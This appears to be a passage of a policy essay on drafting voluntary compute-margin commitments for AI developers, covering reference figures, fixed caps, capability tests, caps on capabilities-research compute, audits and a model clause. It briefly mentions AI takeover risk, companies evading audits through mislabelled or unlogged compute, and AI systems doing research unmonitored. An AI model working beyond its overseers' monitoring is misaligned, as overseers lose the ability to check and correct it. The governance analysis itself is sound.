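A waiting period gives other analysts time to challenge a new estimate. If increases in the estimate take effect after 90 days and the record grows fivefold a year, the wait makes the promise stricter by a factor of about 1.5. Reductions can take effect at once because they don't risk letting the developer train too large a model.

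### References other than the single largest run

Even when the evidence is good, one company can suddenly multiply the record. The table shows how four possible references would have changed when Grok 3 was released in February 2025, using Epoch AI's estimates and a margin of 5.

| Reference | Day before (FLOP) | Day after (FLOP) | Cap before | Cap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 5.0 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 9.2 × 10^25 |
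| Largest run by the second-ranked developer | 3.8 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 7.6 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Trend line, fivefold a year since GPT-3 | 6 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Largest run, after a 90-day wait | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |

The trend line is the steadiest, but its cap was already more than twice the largest run known the day before, so a developer could have set a record while keeping its commitment. The wait only delays the jump by three months.

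The largest run by the second-ranked developer is a more promising reference. One company cannot raise the cap much by boasting or by a single extravagant run, because a second company has to follow. The figure is also less biased. In the earlier example of five equally large runs, the second-highest estimate would typically be about 1.6 times too high, while the highest would be about three times too high. The reference has to be the second developer rather than the second-largest run because xAI trained the two largest known runs, possibly from the same pretrained model.

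At present, though, nobody outside the second developer knows how large its run is. The run may be OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for which compute estimates range from 6.4 × 10^25 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP. With a margin of 5, the cap could be from 1.3 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. This reference would become attractive if at least two leading developers published their figures.

A drafter could also define the frontier as the ten largest runs. To measure how fast training costs were growing, Cottier and colleagues selected models that ranked in the top ten by compute when they came out. They compared this with three other methods. Most gave similar results, but selecting models by their distance from the compute trend left out many early ones and made cost growth look slower. Using the top three, five or twenty models made little difference to the growth rate. They preferred a ranking because it depends only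 on whether the database contains the largest models, whereas a quantile or a trend also shifts when someone adds smaller ones.

However, they were measuring growth, and a cap depends on the level of compute. Suppose the largest run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the next nine took 5 × 10^25 each. The mean is 9.5 × 10^25, and it rises by about half if the largest run doubles. The median is 5 × 10^25 and does not change. A developer that used the median and wanted a cap of 10^26 would have to set k at 0.5, which no reader would recognise as a margin. The method also needs ten reliable estimates, and Epoch AI has no figure for eight of the 33 models on its list.

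For now, the largest run with a qualifying estimate seems the best choice, with a second limit to contain the jumps.

### The margin and the date

The margin k has to allow for errors in the record and for the developer's own efficiency. If the record may be three times too high and the developer gets three times as much out of each operation as the company that set it, k has to be more than 9 to keep the developer behind in the worst case. A margin of 5 is enough for either problem alone, while a margin of 10 covers both but lengthens the lag from 12 months to about 17 if the record grows fivefold a year. A drafter who thinks that is too long can choose 5 and add a capability test.

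The cap should be the one that applies on the day training starts, and the developer should tell an auditor its planned total that day. Reporting the plan then establishes the start date and makes it harder to pass off an unplanned extension as part of the original run. The European Commission expects companies to estimate their training compute to within 30%, so a cautious developer with a cap of 10^26 FLOP would plan to use no more than about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

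The published record will often be out of date by then. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to Cottier and colleagues, and OpenAI released it in March 2023. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of about 2.6 in those seven months.

### Adding a second limit

The simplest combined rule is the lower of the margin and a fixed line F:

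cap = the lower of M / k and F

The fixed line, F, stops a rival's announcement from raising the cap without limit. With k at 5 and F at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the fixed line sets the cap once the record passes 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If the record starts at 5 × 10^26 and grows fivefold a year, that would take about eight months. After that, the rule works like any other fixed line.

A developer that finds this too strict could raise the fixed line on a published schedule. A line that starts at 10^26 FLOP and doubles every year reaches 2 × 10^26 after one year and 8 × 10^26 after three. Everyone can calculate it in advance, and neither rivals nor revised estimates can change it. But if the record stayed at 5 × 10^26, the line would overtake it after 2.3 years, so a scheduled line also needs a margin. The schedule should be slow, because methods improve as well. If they improve sixfold a year, a line that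 doubles yearly lets the developer's effective compute grow twelvefold a year.

A capability test covers a developer that leads despite small training runs. Mowshowitz quotes a METR researcher, posting as Tenobrus, who makes a similar point about pretraining loss. He doubts that it is exactly the right measure for slowing AI development, but considers it much better than compute alone because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A capability index score also reflects reinforcement learning, but a test based on it can restrict only what the developer does with a finished model.

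Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, would call such a test conditional, because it applies only when something specific happens. He warns that a conditional rule may bind only some companies, or bind a company one week and not the next. That inconsistency is acceptable here because the compute margin always applies. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a different consequence for crossing a threshold. Exceeding one of its thresholds for AI systems that automate AI research would give companies an incentive to move compute and staff from the risky research to uses such as serving customers and building applications.

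### Limiting the share of compute for research

None of these rules limits the research that makes small runs so effective. Lifland thinks that slowing this research as well would hold AI back much more than just delaying training runs. Larsen and Dean propose limiting it directly by capping the share of compute spent on capabilities research.

A company would first log everything that runs on its chips. The entry for a research job would record its owner, the type of chip, the hours used, the code and the data. It would also link to any jobs or AI agents that the job started and to the agent that started the job, so an auditor could trace automated work back to its origin. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then label each job. Experiments to improve algorithms, the generation of training data and the training of stronger models would count as capabilities research, as would any safety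 work that also makes models more capable.

The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company that is not holding back spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. After the shift, research takes 19% and customers 51%. They estimate that a stricter cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI systems rapidly improve themselves, by about a year. They think this delay is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to negotiate a more durable agreement. They are not very confident in any single detail.

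Each report would describe perhaps 30 projects that the company says are not capabilities research, chosen at random and weighted by compute. If 10% of that compute were mislabelled, and the auditor could recognise it, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be 45% for one report and 97% over six, provided the mislabelling continued. The auditor also has to see the logs behind the descriptions, because the descriptions could be inaccurate.

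Larsen and Dean concede that the basic version of their method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would be under strong pressure to get around it. They think extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. The attacks that worry them most include using outside computing power that is missing from the logs and labelling capabilities research as something else. A company could drift into either without anyone plainly lying, so they want each report to state that the company has done neither.

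An error of 6% is tolerable for a limit on shares but large for a compute margin. If it means 6% of all the company's compute, that fraction of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have performed about 3.2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, three times a cap of 10^26. Even for SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers Epoch AI tracks, the figure is 1.1 × 10^26. An auditor checking a margin therefore has to look for individual large runs as well as add up the totals. The proposed log would help, but its entries for research jobs would need an added field for the model each job trained.

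The share cap also needs the margin. At 15%, OpenAI could still have used 8 × 10^26 FLOP for capabilities research in those 90 days, enough for a run larger than Grok 4. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (posted under their LessWrong usernames, elifland and romeo, 2026), Lifland and Dean consider pairing the cap with a different rule, a lag that lets a company use only models above a certain age for AI research. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a very short version of this. They rate the cap as about equal to such a lag or slightly better, and a combination of the two as best if politics were no obstacle.

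### Who checks

According to Lifland, an auditor has to confirm that the company uses its visible chips as it claims and that it has no hidden ones. Logs help only with the first task. For the second, the auditor needs contracts, invoices and electricity records, including those for rented chips abroad. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong post, goes further. It argues that checking only the total operations used to train a model is not enough to guard against covert development, and calls for evidence about individual workloads. The post addresses an agreement in which a cheater could gain a strategic advantage, so a voluntary promise probably needs less evidence.

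Money can compromise an auditor too. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used $400,000 worth of AI tokens, on credits paid for by OpenAI, to investigate a hack of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. An auditor that needs a company's credits to finish its work is in a weak position to contradict that company, though this case doesn't show that METR was biased. A developer should commit the whole audit budget at the start, before anyone knows the result. California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028, which might eventually give companies a list to choose from.

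The promise should also bar the company from redacting the auditor's verdict on whether a run was too large. The company could still redact supporting details. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss after Anthropic's redactions, and an auditor of a compute margin could publish a similar one.

### After a revision or a breach

A revised estimate should change the cap for future runs, but any run that complied on the day it began should still count as compliant. If a revision could make a finished model non-compliant, developers would have a strong incentive to dispute every downward revision.

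A natural remedy for a real breach is to keep the model out of use until the cap rises to the amount of compute used to train it. The length of that penalty is unpredictable, though, because it depends on how fast the record grows. A model trained with 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP under a cap of 10^26 would be kept out of use for two months if the record grew fivefold a year, and indefinitely if the record stalled. A six-month minimum would at least ensure a meaningful penalty for small breaches when the record is growing quickly.

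The drafter also has to allow for the developer changing its mind. If the promise has no way out, the company may be tempted to reinterpret the wording when competition becomes intense. It is better to require a notice period, so that rivals and the public learn of the change before the larger run starts. Larsen and colleagues expect that developers would have to amend a limit on loss repeatedly as loopholes were found, and a compute margin would surely need repeated amendment too.

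### A model clause

These choices could be written as follows, with figures that a developer would adjust to its own aims.

> The company will not train any model with more than one-fifth of the reference figure or more than 3 × 10^26 operations, whichever is lower. The reference figure is Epoch AI's central estimate for the largest training run by any other developer, counting only runs for which Epoch AI has published its evidence and a 90% range no wider than a factor of three in either direction. Increases in the figure take effect 90 days after publication, and reductions take effect immediately. A model's total includes pretraining, reinforcement learning and all later training, the generation of its training data and practice attempts, and the training behind any existing parameters it starts from, even if the company abandons the model or never releases it. Before training starts,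 the company will give an independent auditor a planned total, which must fit the limit on that day. Training beyond the plan counts as a new start, and the whole total must then fit the limit on the new day. If a model scores higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in the auditor's tests, than every model other developers have released, the company will not release it or use it to develop other models until one of theirs matches it. The auditor will have access to records for every chip the company owns or rents, and will report publicly each quarter whether the company kept these terms. If a run exceeds its limit, the company will stop it and will not use the model until at least six months have passed and the limit has reached the model's total. The company may change or end this promise only with six months' public notice, and no change will apply to a run already under way.

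The clause leaves out the training of a larger model used in distillation, so a company could distil a rival's record-sized model and be restrained only by the capability test.

### Four tests of the clause

Suppose that Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP qualifies as the reference figure, so the limit is 10^26.

Suppose a rival announces on stage that its new model took ten times as much compute as Grok 4, and publishes nothing else. Under a promise only to stay a factor of 5 below the largest run, the limit would rise to 10^27 FLOP, twice the compute used for Grok 4. Under the clause, it stays at 10^26 FLOP, because a run counts only if Epoch AI "has published its evidence". A developer that started a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP the following week would be in breach. If Epoch AI later published a qualifying estimate of 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the limit would rise 90 days after that, but only to the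 fixed cap of 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

Next, Epoch AI cuts its estimate for Grok 4 by a third, to 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, while the developer is halfway through a run with a planned total of 9 × 10^25. The developer has kept its promise and may finish the run, because the plan had to fit the limit on the day training started. The revised record will be only 3.7 times the compute of the finished model. If the estimate for Grok 3 stayed at 4.6 × 10^26, Grok 3 would become the reference, and the limit for the next run would fall only to 9.2 × 10^25. But the estimate for Grok 4 relies partly on the one for Grok 3, so Epoch AI would probably cut both, and the limit would fall to 6.7 × 10^25. The developer could not then train its finished model any further.

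In the third case, a developer has finished a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP, as planned, and decides to add a reinforcement-learning stage of 6 × 10^25. The developer breaches the commitment when the total passes 10^26, halfway through the added compute. The deciding words are "reinforcement learning" and "the whole total". A promise that counted only pretraining would have allowed any amount of reinforcement learning, and the effect on capability could be large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. The developer could have added 3 × 10^25 without a breach, or waited for the limit to rise.

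Finally, a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP turns out to be the most capable in the world. The developer has kept its promise so far, because the model is within the limit on compute. It would break the promise if it released the model, or used it to develop other models, before a rival's model matched it. If the model leads by 3 points, as Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra in Anthropic's tests, and rivals gain 16.6 points a year, the developer would have to wait about two months.

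This term would probably be the hardest for a company to accept. It would have applied to Anthropic in 2026 whenever a model within the margin also led the field. Without it, a company could sell the strongest model in the world and truthfully advertise that its training runs are a fifth the size of the largest known run. A developer that refuses the term should describe its promise as a limit on the size of its runs, and not claim that it stays behind the frontier.

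### Signs of an empty promise

An outside auditor should first ask whether the limit ever affected a decision. If a developer's largest planned run was 3 × 10^25 FLOP and its limit was 10^26, it kept the promise by doing what it would have done anyway. The best evidence of restraint is a run that the developer reduced or postponed because of the limit, documented in dated plans that the auditor has seen. Several years without such a run would suggest that k is too small or that the developer does not aim to train at that scale.

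A judge can find loopholes in a promise's wording before any training begins. Phrases such as "released models", "pretraining compute" or "most of our models" allow a larger run that the promise doesn't cover. A promise that needs clarifying afterwards, as backslashN found Anthropic's disclosure did, is poorly drafted at best. A judge should be equally suspicious of a promise that names no estimator, because the company can plan its run first and then choose the highest estimate of the largest known run.

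Other bad signs are reports that give percentages without a total, an auditor that cannot publish an unfavourable verdict, and an exception that applies whenever the company thinks a rival is behaving less responsibly. The company will nearly always think this of some rival, so the exception could cancel the promise at any time.

A judge should also watch what the company does with the compute it saves. If its runs stay small while its spending on capabilities research grows and its models overtake those of larger rivals, the margin is not slowing it down. For 2027, Lorica plans to follow what share of model development AI systems carry out, and whether companies' monitoring of their systems improves. A developer that keeps its margin but hands more of its research to AI systems it cannot monitor is still racing.
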